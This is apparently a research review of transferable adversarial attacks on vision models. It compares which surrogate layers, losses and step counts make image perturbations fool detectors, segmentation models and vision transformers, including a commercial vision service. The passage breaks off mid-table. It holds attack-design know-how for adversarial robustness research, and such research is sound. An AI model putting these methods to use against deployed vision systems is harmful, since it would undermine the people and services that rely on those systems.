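Object detectors and segmentation models don't have to share the surrogate's classes or predict one label per image. If late features are specific to the surrogate's task, the best layer to attack should lie some way before the output. The main test of this prediction is a layer sweep by Lu and colleagues. They used their dispersion reduction attack, which flattens a feature map by lowering its standard deviation.

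### The dispersion reduction sweep

Lu and colleagues attacked different convolutional layers of VGG-16 and tested the perturbed PASCAL VOC images on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and two segmentation models, DeepLabv3 and FCN. They scored the detectors by mAP and the segmentation models by mIoU. Attacks on the middle layers lowered the scores more than attacks near the input or the output.

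They also measured the standard deviation of each layer's features before and after the attack, and found that it fell most in the middle layers. In their explanation, the pixel budget limits the fall near the input, while near the output the standard deviation is already too small to fall much. They suggest that a tester could use the size of the fall to find a good layer to attack.

For their main experiments, they chose one "middle" layer in each of three surrogates.

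| Surrogate | Attacked layer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | conv3-3 | 7th of 13 convolutions (54%) |
| Inception-v3 | End of group A | 3rd of 11 inception modules (27%) |
| ResNet-152 | conv3-8-3 | End of the 11th of 50 blocks (22%) |

Only the VGG-16 layer is close to halfway through its network. The ResNet-152 layer is the last in the block that Zhang and colleagues found most effective against fine-grained classifiers.

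An earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), gives numbers for a smaller comparison of attacks on three layers in each of two surrogates, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows mAP for the two detectors and accuracy for the two classifiers, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

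| Surrogate | Attacked layer | YOLOv3 (detector) | RetinaNet (detector) | DenseNet (classifier) | Inception-v3 (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Shallow, conv1-2 | 42.3 | 31.8 | 29.3% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16 | Middle, conv3-3 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| VGG-16 | Deep, conv5-1 | 41.5 | 34.0 | 44.8% | 35.5% |
| ResNet-152 | Shallow, conv1 | 57.3 | 28.3 | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Middle, conv3-8-3 | 41.6 | 29.5 | 34.7% | 25.8% |
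| ResNet-152 | Deep, conv5-3-3 | 38.5 | 20.5 | 41.5% | 28.4% |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the middle layer is clearly the best against both detectors. With ResNet-152, it is the best only against the classifiers. Contrary to what the simple trade-off predicts, the deep layer works better against the detectors, lowering RetinaNet's score by 9.0 points more than the middle layer does and YOLOv3's by 3.1 points more.

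Jia and colleagues nevertheless concluded that middle layers work better against both kinds of target, and the later paper kept conv3-8-3 for ResNet-152. The evidence that attacks on middle layers transfer best across tasks therefore comes mostly from VGG-16.

### Is the peak due to the features or the loss?

Part of the explanation applies only to this loss. A standard deviation can't fall below zero, so an attack can reduce it only slightly in a layer where it is already small. An attack that pushes features away from their clean values doesn't have this bound, so its best layer could be deeper. The limit near the input, however, affects any loss.

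The absolute fall in spread also can't explain the damage by itself, because it depends on the scale of the layer. Suppose someone multiplies the weights and biases of one VGG-16 layer by a positive constant c and divides the weights of the next layer by c. ReLU and max pooling preserve this scaling, so the network's output stays exactly the same. But for any perturbed image x′, the fall in spread at the rescaled layer becomes

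Std(c·f_L(x)) − Std(c·f_L(x′)) = c · [ Std(f_L(x)) − Std(f_L(x′)) ].

With c = 10, the same image produces ten times the fall in spread but does exactly the same damage to every target. The relative fall, 1 − Std(f_L(x′))/Std(f_L(x)), doesn't change with c, so it allows a fairer comparison between layers. A late layer with a small spread could lose most of it and still show only a small absolute fall.

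A different loss also works well at conv3-3. In *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) maximised neural representation distortion, their name for the distance ‖f_L(x′) − f_L(x)‖, at conv3-3 of VGG-16. The attack starts from random noise and runs for up to 100 steps. They tested it on RetinaNet with COCO photographs and on SegNet-Basic, a segmentation model, with street scenes.

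| Perturbation budget | RetinaNet, mAP | SegNet-Basic, pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.8 | 79.7% |
| 8 out of 255 | 22.8 | 52.5% |
| 16 out of 255 | 5.2 | 32.6% |

An attack on conv3-3 can evidently damage other tasks without flattening the features. But Naseer and colleagues don't report comparing layers, so we can't tell whether their loss also works best there. They chose conv3-3 because earlier work had found that attacks computed on VGG networks transfer well, which is a reason to use VGG but not to pick that layer.

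A tester could separate the two explanations by running both losses at all 13 convolutions of VGG-16 against the same targets. If both losses worked best at about the same layer, the features would be the more likely cause. If the distance loss worked best at a later layer, the floor on the spread would probably explain part of the original result.

### Results against detectors and segmentation models

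In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues compared dispersion reduction with four attacks on the surrogate's output, using images from COCO and PASCAL VOC. Averaged over the three surrogates, dispersion reduction left five detectors with 12.8 mAP and two segmentation models with 20.0 mIoU. The lowest averages among the output attacks were 16.7 mAP and 25.9 mIoU, both from variants of MI-FGSM that randomly resize the image during the attack.

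These results again use the four models from the layer sweep and images from VOC, so choosing the layer on the test targets could have inflated them. This is unlikely to explain all of dispersion reduction's lead, because it also beat every baseline on SSD and Mask R-CNN, which appeared in neither layer comparison, with all three surrogates and both datasets. It lost only five of the 30 detection comparisons, all of them in attacks on YOLOv3, which was in the sweep.

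The number of steps makes a bigger difference. Dispersion reduction always ran for 100 steps, while the averages for the other attacks combine runs of 20 and 100 steps. In the 100-step runs alone, the best output attacks left 14.7 mAP and 23.3 mIoU, so dispersion reduction's lead falls from 3.9 to 1.9 points for detection and from 5.9 to 3.3 for segmentation. Even this fairer comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the attacks use different losses.

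The advantage can vary with the surrogate, as in tests of Google's commercial vision service on reading text, a task quite unlike classifying ImageNet photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the service correctly recognised only 4.1% of words under the attack, compared with 15.9% under MI-FGSM. With ResNet-152, the average precision for locating text was 34.6, almost the same as the 34.2 under the best output attack. Each test used only 100 images, and Google's backbones are unknown.

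### Few sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Few recent sweeps help with cross-task transfer, and none of those described here changes both the task and the backbone between surrogate and target. Wu and colleagues, for example, swept self-supervised transformers but reported results only for classifiers.

Pulfer and colleagues come closest to this kind of sweep for a general-purpose encoder. Besides the Pascal VOC classifier, they trained a segmentation head on the same frozen DINOv2 transformer and attacked each of the transformer's 12 layers. Attacking the image patches' features lowered the segmentation head's score from 81.4 mIoU on clean images to 38.8 at layer 1, 21.3 at layer 3, 50.1 at layer 5 and 11.5 at layer 12. When they attacked the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image, the attack was again strongest at the last layer and weakest at layer 5.

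Changing the task had little effect on which layers were good to attack. In the published scores for the attack on patch features, the rank correlation between segmentation and classification is 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order of layers. But both heads take their input from the last layer of the same frozen encoder, which favours attacks on late layers, and the result could be different with another backbone.

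This curve is almost the reverse of the one for VGG-16, with attacks on the middle layers doing the least damage. The two experiments differ in architecture, training, loss and whether the target shares the surrogate's weights, so it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. Still, attacks that damage several tasks don't always work best at the middle layers.

In another recent sweep, the target has a different encoder from the surrogate but does the same task. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) attacks segmentation models with a loss that pushes features away from their clean values and makes similar regions of the image less alike. The paper reports that attacks on middle encoder layers transfer best and that attacks on late layers overfit to the surrogate.

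The positions they chose vary much more than this description suggests. For ResNet-101, they name the tenth block of the stage Conv3_x, which normally has only four blocks. They probably mean the stage that PyTorch calls layer3, which would put the attacked layer at block 17 of 33 in ResNet-101 and block 9 of 16 in ResNet-50. In the transformer encoders, however, they attacked early layers, the first of eight in MiT-B0 and, by the usual numbering, the third of 24 blocks in Swin Small.

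*Corrupting Attention* (2026) sweeps the six encoder layers of DETR, a detection transformer, with an objective based on attention dispersion. Attacking the final layer is by far the most effective and leaves only 0.97 mAP. The paper attributes this to the final layer feeding directly into the decoder, which produces the boxes. A dispersion objective therefore doesn't always work best on middle layers, although this one acts on attention rather than a convolutional feature map. Because the attack uses DETR's own weights, the sweep measures strength on the surrogate, not transfer to other models.

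### When the target inherits its backbone

An object detector usually starts from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet. Its builders add layers that predict bounding boxes, then train all or much of the model on a detection dataset. If that training changes the backbone's features only a little, the detector uses much the same features as the original classifier, as a fine-tuned classifier can.

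When the target's backbone was pre-trained as an ImageNet classifier, cross-task transfer is partly cross-model transfer. An attack that goes from VGG-16 to a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone may succeed mainly because it transfers between two ImageNet classifiers, one of which now has a detector on top. Its success would be poor evidence that every vision task needs the attacked features. Naseer and colleagues present RetinaNet and SegNet as examples of networks pre-trained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, so this confound can arise with both.

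In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) give evidence that the backbone can matter more than the task. They tested six detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately, all fine-tuned on the same driving dataset. The attacks changed pixels by up to 16 out of 255 and targeted each model's output, so the experiment includes no layer sweep.

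The table shows what share of their clean mAP other models kept under attacks computed on a detector (Faster R-CNN) and a segmentation model (Mask R-CNN), both with ResNet-50 backbones. Cells that cover two targets list both values.

| Target's backbone | From detector to detectors | From detector to segmentation models | From segmentation model to segmentation models | From segmentation model to detectors |
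|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8% | 8%, 8% | 4% | 25%, 29% |
| ResNet-101 | 25%, 26% | 20%, 20% | 21%, 21% | 48%, 48% |
| Transformer | 43%, 53% | 45% | 46% | 61%, 65% |

Changing the target's task barely affects the attack computed on the detector, but changing the backbone weakens it a lot. The attack computed on the segmentation model also weakens as the backbone changes, but the task matters too. Detectors with the same ResNet-50 backbone kept 25% to 29% of their score, while the other segmentation model kept 4%. Finding objects and outlining them are closely related tasks, so the task could matter more for a less similar pair.

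The two heads on the frozen DINOv2 encoder show the confound more directly. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the classifier's output, the segmentation score also fell from 81.4 to 19.8 mIoU. An attack on the segmentation output lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%. Neither attack targeted an internal layer, but both transferred to the other task because the heads shared an encoder.

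Attacks were much weaker when the encoder changed and the task stayed the same. A last-layer attack computed on iBOT, another self-supervised transformer, lowered a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy from 90.5% on clean images to 85.5%, even though the perturbations were about two and a half times larger than in the previous test. A stronger optimiser with random changes to the image lowered accuracy to 39.2%, so encoders do share features that a strong enough attack can exploit.

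The surrogate need not come from the same family as the target's backbone. The next table shows how much of each target's score remained after the attack in Lu and colleagues' main experiments on ImageNet photographs. As in the test of Google's service, the model's output on clean images counts as 100.

| Target and backbone | From VGG-16 | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
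| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| SSD, MobileNet | 4.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | 17.0 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | 12.4 | 17.2 | 15.3 |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 20.5 |

VGG-16 is a better surrogate than ResNet-152 against all seven targets, including the five with ResNet backbones, so sharing an architecture family with the target is not decisive. YOLOv3, the only target built on DarkNet-53, is the most resistant detector, but SSD also has a backbone unlike any of the surrogates and is far easier to attack.

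Among segmentation models too, a shared architecture family doesn't reliably predict how well an attack transfers. An attack that Park and colleagues computed on a model with a ResNet-50 encoder cut a similar model with a ResNet-101 encoder from 65.7 to 5.1 mIoU, while two transformer models still scored 41.3 and 47.3. But an attack computed on the transformer SegFormer left a ResNet-50 model with only 10.1 mIoU and another transformer, Mask2Former, with 39.9.

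These results weaken the claim that architecture explains the transfer, but inherited features could still explain it. VGG-16 and a detector's ResNet-50 backbone could have learned similar features from ImageNet, because classifiers with different designs partly converge on the same ones.

### A control for inherited features

To separate the two explanations, a tester needs a detector that doesn't start from ImageNet weights. The tester could train two copies of the same detector on the same images and boxes, one starting from an ImageNet backbone and the other from random weights, until their clean mAP is about equal. The tester would then run the same layer sweep against both copies and the ImageNet classifier that supplied the first copy's backbone.

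Let r_L be the share of a target's clean score that remains after an attack on layer L. At each layer, the contribution of the inherited weights is then

r_L(detector from random weights) − r_L(detector from ImageNet weights).

A large positive difference would mean that the attack works much better when the target has inherited its features from ImageNet training. A difference that was small for shallow layers and large for deep ones would support the idea that many tasks share early features, while late features transfer mainly through ImageNet training. If the difference were small at every layer, inheritance would not explain the cross-task results.

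Comparing the ImageNet classifier with the detector built from it would show how much changing the task matters, although detection training also alters the backbone. Freezing the backbone in a third copy of the detector would remove that complication. The tester should repeat the training with several random seeds, since two detectors trained the same way can respond differently to an attack. Replacing ResNet-50 with DarkNet-53 would be a poor substitute for training from random weights, because it changes the architecture and may still leave the detector with features learned from ImageNet.

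## Whether the best depth carries over to another backbone

A tester who has found a good layer in one surrogate would like to choose a layer in the next without running another sweep. Layer names and numbers differ between networks, so the natural way to match layers is by relative depth. If a layer three-quarters of the way through one network works well, the tester would try the layer three-quarters of the way through the other. This works only if the best relative depth is roughly the same across backbones.

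### The layers that papers chose

The table below lists convolutional backbones for which at least two papers name an attacked layer. Relative depth counts convolutions in VGG, residual blocks in ResNets and inception modules in Inception-v3. The table omits DenseNet-121 because its best layer already ranged from 31% to 100% of the way through the network in the classifier sweeps. The one paper not discussed earlier, *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), changed the guide-direction attack to update its guide at every step instead of keeping the first one.

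| Backbone | Paper | Attacked layer | Relative depth | Loss | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Naseer and colleagues, 2018 | conv3-3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | Distance from clean features | Cross-task |
| | Lu and colleagues, 2019 | conv3-3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | Spread | Cross-task |
| | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Third pooling layer | 7 of 13 (54%) | Cosine | Cross-domain |
| VGG-19 | Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019 | Layer 6 | 9 of 16 (56%) | Distance to a reference image | Cross-model |
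| | Gao and colleagues, 2021 | Layer 10 or 14 | 81% or 100% | Match to a reference image | Cross-model |
| | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Third pooling layer | 8 of 16 (50%) | Cosine | Cross-domain |
| ResNet-50 | Inkawhich and colleagues, 2020 | 12th block | 12 of 16 (75%) | Resemblance to a class | Cross-model |
| | Gao and colleagues, 2021 | 12th or 15th block | 75% or 94% | Match to a reference image | Cross-model |
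| | Park and colleagues, 2025 | Probably the 9th block | 9 of 16 (56%) | Distance and similarity between regions | Cross-model, segmentation |
| ResNet-101 | Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021 | End of the third group | 30 of 33 (91%) | Alignment with a guide | Cross-model |
| | Park and colleagues, 2025 | Probably the 17th block | 17 of 33 (52%) | Distance and similarity between regions | Cross-model, segmentation |
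| ResNet-152 | Lu and colleagues, 2019 | Conv3_8 | 11 of 50 (22%) | Spread | Cross-task |
| | Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021 | End of the second group (Conv3_8) | 11 of 50 (22%) | Alignment with a guide | Cross-model |
| | Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Conv3_8 | 11 of 50 (22%) | Cosine | Cross-domain |
| Inception-v3 | Huang and colleagues, 2019 | Conv2d_4a | 0 of 11 (0%) | Projection on a guide | Cross-model |
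| | Lu and colleagues, 2019 | End of group A | 3 of 11 (27%) | Spread | Cross-task |
| | Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021 | Mixed6c | 6 of 11 (55%) | Alignment with a guide | Cross-model |
| | Gao and colleagues, 2021 | Layer 8 or 11 | 55% or 82% | Match to a reference image | Cross-model |
| | *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features*, 2025 | Mixed5b | 1 of 11 (9%) | Weighted features | Cross-model |

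ResNet-152 seems to provide the strongest evidence that the best depth is stable. Three papers attack the same block, Conv3_8, each with a different loss and kind of target. Papers that attack VGG-16 show similar agreement on the layer.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lu and colleagues showed a full sweep of layers only for VGG-16, and Jia and colleagues did more damage to detectors by attacking a deeper layer of ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues found Conv3_8 best for only one of their three groups of targets, and they used the attack of Lu and colleagues as a baseline, so the two choices may not be independent. Researchers also tend to attack the end of a group of blocks, and ResNet-152 has only four groups, so some agreement would happen by chance.

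For Inception-v3, the chosen layers range from just before the first module to the ninth of 11. Different losses and targets could explain much but not all of that range. Huang and colleagues ran the guide-direction attack against Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, as did Wang, Guo and colleagues, but the two groups chose layers six modules apart.

Their results are still close. Attacking Conv2d_4a with a guide from an attack that disturbs all layers left the two targets with 16.3% and 21.7% accuracy. Attacking Mixed6c with a guide from MI-FGSM succeeded on 82.1% and 78.6% of images, or accuracies of about 18% and 21%. Switching the guide at Conv2d_4a to one from an attack that randomly resizes the image made a larger difference, leaving 26.7% and 29.3% accuracy. The two papers used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that success may vary little with depth in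 this part of Inception-v3. If so, papers could pick very different layers without really disagreeing.

### What relative depth measures

A layer's relative depth also depends on whether one counts blocks or groups. Conv3_8 is 22% of the way through ResNet-152 by blocks but 50% by groups. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have the same design and differ only in how many blocks the second and third groups contain. Wang, Guo and colleagues attacked the end of the third group in ResNet-101 and the end of the second in ResNet-152. These layers are at 91% and 22% by blocks, although they are only one group apart.

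Feature map size may be a better way than relative depth to match layers across convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues attacked layers at 54% of VGG-16, 50% of VGG-19, 22% of ResNet-152 and 22% of DenseNet-169 (the end of its second dense block). For an image 224 pixels wide, all four layers output a grid of 28 by 28 positions. None of these papers tests whether matching grid size gives a smaller selection loss than matching relative depth. Grid size can't distinguish the layers of a standard vision transformer, because they all have the same number of positions.

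A fairer test of relative depth runs one attack on several backbones, and the CIFAR-10 experiments of Huang and colleagues come close to this. When MI-FGSM supplied the guide, each surrogate had a single layer that was best in hindsight against all three of its targets. That layer came after 6 of 8 blocks in ResNet18, 6 of 8 in SENet18 and 42 of 58 dense layers in DenseNet121. The relative depths are nearly the same, at 75%, 75% and 72%.

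The fourth surrogate, GoogLeNet, does not fit the pattern. Its best layer came after the second of nine inception modules, or 22% of the depth. When a different attack, DeepFool, supplied the guide, the best layer moved to the eighth module, or 89%. Using 75% depth on GoogLeNet might not lose much, since its early and late layers differed little under MI-FGSM. But the best depth did not carry over to GoogLeNet, even with the same dataset, budget and loss.

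### Three transformers that differ only in training

These convolutional networks differ in architecture but all learned from labels. Zheng and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. They used three ViT-Base vision transformers, each with 12 layers and pre-trained on ImageNet. MAE and DINO learned without labels, while AugReg learned from labels with heavy data augmentation and regularisation.

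Their Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) computes a perturbation on one of these models and applies it to a fine-tuned copy. Unlike Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, it fits a separate perturbation to each image, with a budget of 10 out of 255. Its objective is the average token cosine similarity. A token is the vector that a transformer layer outputs for one image patch, plus one extra token for the whole image. For layer L with T tokens,

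S_L(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σ cos( f_L(x)_t , f_L(x′)_t ),

where the sum runs over the tokens t. The value is 1 if the attack has not turned any token and 0 if, on average, it has turned them by a right angle. The attack makes S_L as small as possible. (The update rule printed in the paper adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the similarity, so an implementation has to subtract it.)

A simpler measure would flatten all 197 tokens of 768 numbers into one vector of 151,296 numbers and take a single cosine. Zheng and colleagues avoid this because they expect cosines between such long vectors to converge on the same value. The single cosine also gives the most weight to the tokens with the largest vectors, while the average treats every patch equally. In most of their comparisons, the averaged version was only slightly stronger than the single cosine.

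Zheng and colleagues attacked each layer separately on CIFAR-10 images and recorded how far the similarity at that layer fell. The lowest values came at these layers:

| Pre-training | Most vulnerable layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 to 3 | 8% to 25% |
| DINO | 7 to 9 | 58% to 75% |
| AugReg | 11 and 12 | 92% to 100% |

The three transformers have the same architecture, number of layers and pre-training images, yet their most vulnerable layer ranges from the first to the last. Training can evidently matter as much as architecture, and the best relative depth to attack in one of these transformers would be a poor guess for another.

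"Most vulnerable" here refers to the surrogate, because the similarity measures how far the attack can turn the surrogate's own features. Zheng and colleagues argue that this similarity also predicts damage to the target. On CIFAR-10 models, they found that attacks were more successful when the similarity was lower, whichever layer they used.

Their appendix complicates this for AugReg. It compares the actual success of attacks on individual layers, averaged over ten fine-tuned datasets. Shallow layers were again best for MAE, but middle layers were best for both DINO and AugReg. The appendix's comparison of loss functions therefore uses layer 1 for MAE and layer 8 for the other two. Judged by damage to the target, the three transformers need two different depths rather than three. The last layers may be less effective for AugReg because full fine-tuning rewrites them, so turning the surrogate's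 features there no longer has the same effect on the target.

### How DTA picks its layers

Attacking all 12 layers separately would take 12 runs per image. DTA needs at most three:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the image and attack layer 1 for three large steps. If the similarity at layer 1 falls below 0.25, stop and use this image.
2. Otherwise start again with new noise and attack the layers from one-third of the way through to the end together, by minimising the sum of their similarities for 20 steps. In ViT-Base these are layers 4 to 12.
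3. Rank these layers by the similarity each has reached and keep the four lowest.
4. Start once more and attack only those four layers together for another 20 steps.

The second step relies on the experimental observation that attacking the middle and deep layers together gives much the same ranking as attacking them one by one. The procedure takes at most 43 steps, compared with 240 for twelve separate 20-step attacks. It never considers layers 2 and 3 of a 12-layer model. Because it runs on each image separately, it can choose different layers for two photographs even when the surrogate is the same.

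The threshold controls how often the attack stays at the first layer. At 0 it would nearly always move on to deeper layers, and at 1 it would always stay. The attack succeeded most often at 0.2 in the appendix, although the main experiments used 0.25.

### What a fixed layer costs

The main results compare DTA with two attacks that each use a fixed layer. Ban and Dong's universal perturbation attacks the first layer, and the distance attack of Naseer and colleagues is applied here at layer 8. The table gives the share of images that fully fine-tuned models misclassified, averaged over ten datasets. The first row, calculated from the clean accuracies in the appendix, gives the share misclassified without an attack.

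| Attack | Attacked layer | AugReg | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4% | 11.7% | 17.6% |
| Universal perturbation | 1 | 34.4% | 23.0% | 94.7% |
| Distance from clean features | 8 | 93.6% | 82.5% | 71.4% |
| DTA | Chosen for each image | 96.4% | 88.1% | 94.8% |

Within each row, the attack, layer and architecture are the same. The first-layer attack is very effective against models that started from MAE, but it adds only 11 points to the errors of models that started from DINO. At layer 8 the order reverses, and models that started from MAE are the hardest of the three to attack. These results are stronger evidence than the similarity curves because they measure the target models' errors.

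The margins between rows are less informative, since the three attacks differ in loss as well as layer, and it is harder to fool a model with a universal perturbation than with one fitted to each image. Zheng and colleagues also report the best result for each attack after tuning its settings, which may overstate the success of all three. DTA's success rates on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are also mostly near a ceiling of 90%, the error rate of a model that guesses at random among ten classes.

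Another reason to be cautious about differences of a few points is that the paper reports two success rates for DTA in what appears to be the same setting. For AugReg models fine-tuned on SVHN, one table gives 89.9% and another gives 71.2%.

Averaged over the three kinds of pre-training, DTA reached 93.1% with full fine-tuning, 95.2% with LoRA and 95.3% with AdaptFormer, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small modules beside them. How much a badly chosen layer weakens the attack also depends on the fine-tuning method. Against models that started from MAE, the attack on layer 8 reached 71.4% after full fine-tuning and 73.0% after LoRA, but 90.4% after AdaptFormer.

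The weakness of MAE's early layers extends to other tasks. Zheng and colleagues attacked an object detector and a segmentation model that both started from MAE.

| Attack | Detector, mAP | Segmentation, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 48.1 |
| Distance from clean features, layer 8 | 45.8 | 24.0 |
| Universal perturbation, layer 1 | 35.7 | 17.5 |
| DTA | 35.6 | 15.5 |

The first-layer attack uses one pattern for all images, but it again beats the attack on layer 8. So a shallow layer seems to be a good choice for attacking fine-tuned copies of MAE, whether they do classification, detection or segmentation.

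Zheng and colleagues suspect that MAE's early layers are fundamental because its deep layers gradually rebuild the image from them, while DINO and AugReg mainly group images by their deep features. They also suggest that supervised models are vulnerable in the middle and deep layers and self-supervised ones in the shallow layers. Their own results contradict the claim about self-supervised models, since DINO is self-supervised and its middle layers are the most vulnerable. The training task seems to matter more than whether it uses labels.

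Relative depth is a better guide to the best layer when only the size of the model changes. Zheng and colleagues report that the attack worked best at layer 8 of 12 in ViT-Small and ViT-Base and at layer 16 of 24 in ViT-Large, which is two-thirds of the way through each model. The success rates differed more between sizes, averaging 91.2% with ViT-Base but 58.2% with ViT-Large for AugReg models fine-tuned on four datasets.

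### The same transformers against unrelated targets

Wu and colleagues found that the early layers of MAE are a poor place to attack it when the target is an unrelated model, which suggests that these layers are not simply MAE's weak point. Their attack, dSVA, uses layer 10 of both MAE and DINO, and they tested it on ImageNet classifiers that share no weights with either. Layer 11 is the final one in their numbering, so they evidently count the 12 layers from zero, which puts layer 10 at 92% of the way through.

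For MAE, the recommended layer is therefore near the input in one paper and near the output in the other, despite the same architecture and the same kind of pre-training. This is probably because the attacks have different targets. A fine-tuned copy inherits MAE's early layers, whereas an unrelated network has learned its own. Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence that disturbances survive fine-tuning. At layer 8, the features of perturbed images were more similar between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models than the features of clean images were. But the attacks also differ in method, since one fits a perturbation to each image and the other trains a generator. Running one attack at both depths of MAE, against fine-tuned copies and unrelated classifiers, would show whether the target explains the difference.

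The attacks also disturb different features. Zheng and colleagues used the tokens that a layer outputs. Inside each transformer layer, the attention mechanism first computes three other vectors from every incoming token t:

query = W_q t,  key = W_k t,  value = W_v t,

where the W are learned matrices. The layer compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches to decide how much attention to pay to each, then mixes their values accordingly. It then processes the result further to produce its output tokens.

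Wu and colleagues trained generators against each of these four features at layer 10. Keys worked best for DINO and queries for MAE. Output tokens were the weakest for both, by a clearer margin for MAE. In a plot of the features' main directions of variation, values and tokens also looked noisier than queries and keys.

Wu and colleagues' explanation for DINO is doubtful. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher, and they link the student's view of the image to the query and the teacher's view to the key. In contrastive learning, those terms refer to whole encoded images, but in attention both networks compute their own queries and keys, so the shared terms don't justify the link. The measured difference between keys and queries for DINO was also small.

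The choice of feature also slightly changes the depth. A layer computes its queries and keys from the previous layer's output tokens, so an attack on the keys of layer 10 acts on features that have not yet passed through most of that layer. Keys and output tokens from the same layer are therefore almost one layer apart in depth. Wu and colleagues compared the four features only at layer 10, so the best layer for tokens could be different.

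Averaged over the 12 targets, the DINO version fooled 65.1% of images and the MAE version 66.4%. Zhang and colleagues' cosine attack fooled only 26.1% when it used a transformer of the same size trained with labels, but 53.2% when it used ResNet-152. An attack on the output of the same label-trained transformer reached 75.6%, so the transformer itself was not a poor surrogate. Wu and colleagues do not name the layer they used for the cosine attack on this transformer. A badly chosen layer could partly explain the weak result, as could the use of output tokens.

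The same doubt applies to their claim that self-supervised features transfer better than supervised ones. They compared the three transformers under identical conditions, which presumably means at the same layer. If the best depth depends on training, using the same layer can favour one model over another, so a fair comparison would attack each transformer at its own best layer.

### When the attack adds noise instead

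The best depth also depends on what the attack does at the layer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*, add random noise to the features at one layer of the surrogate,

f_L(x′) + η, with η drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ,

and then run MI-FGSM on the noisy surrogate. The noise changes at every step, so the perturbation can't rely on fine details of one network. This is not a feature disruption attack, because the objective is still the label and the layer only supplies variety.

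The test used eight surrogate models, 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255. Attacking the first layer worked best for all four convolutional networks. The table shows each surrogate's average success against the other seven models.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM alone | With noise at the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.7% | 67.5% |
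| VGG-19 | 44.1% | 55.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 51.8% | 59.2% |

In the feature disruption sweeps, by contrast, the best layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were in the middle or later. The difference makes sense because the pixel budget lets a disruption attack change the first layer's features only slightly, while noise added directly to the features isn't bound by that budget and can vary everything the later layers compute. Wang, Yao and colleagues compare adding this noise to randomly altering the input image, a common way to improve transfer, except that the noise alters every channel of the first layer.

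The best depth differed across the four transformers in the study. Noise worked best in the first block of Swin, early in the second stage of PiT, around the middle of ViT-B/16 and at the start of the third stage of Visformer. Depth made little difference for ViT-B/16, but Visformer's success rate ranged from 37.0% to 74.2%. Visformer reached 63.8% without any noise, so adding noise at the wrong layer could make the attack much less successful.

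In ResNet-50, the best and worst positions were almost next to each other. Noise after the first convolution gave 61.9% in the layer comparison, while noise after the pooling layer that soon follows gave 46.6%, 9 points below MI-FGSM alone. Relative depth can hardly explain such a drop, but the scale of the features might, because normalisation, a ReLU and pooling come between the two positions and σ stayed the same. Noise that is mild at one position could overwhelm the features at the other. Setting σ to a fixed fraction of the spread of each layer's features would show how much of the effect is due to depth.

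## Predicting a good layer from the surrogate alone

The best depth varies so much between backbones that a tester has to find it again for each new surrogate. A layer sweep against other models would find it, but the tester may not have suitable models. Several papers instead choose the layer from measurements on the surrogate. Zheng and colleagues, for example, rank layers by how far an attack rotates their token vectors.

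A rule that uses only the surrogate picks the same layer for every target, which limits how well it can work. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, the best layer came after 3, 11 or all 50 blocks, depending on the group of classifiers they tested. Such a rule can pick at most one of these layers, but it could still be useful if its selection loss were small for every group.

### The last peak in the disturbance

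In 2018, Huang and colleagues left the layer in their guide-direction attack as a setting to tune. Their 2019 paper adds a rule for choosing it. Let x′ be the adversarial example that serves as the guide, and x″ the image that results from attacking layer L. At each layer k of the surrogate, the disturbance ratio is

R_L(k) = ‖f_k(x″) − f_k(x)‖ / ‖f_k(x′) − f_k(x)‖.

A ratio of 2 means that the attack shifted the features at layer k twice as far as the guide did. Multiplying all of a layer's features by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so layers of different scale are comparable. The rule takes four steps:

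1. Run an ordinary attack, such as I-FGSM, for ten steps to get the guide x′.
2. For each candidate layer L, run the guide-direction attack for ten steps to get x″.
3. Pass each x″ through the surrogate and plot R_L(k) against k, averaged over the images.
4. Choose the latest L whose curve still has a peak.

These invented ratios for a four-layer network show how to read the curves.

| Attacked layer | Ratio at layer 1 | Ratio at layer 2 | Ratio at layer 3 | Ratio at layer 4 |
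|---|---|---|---|---|
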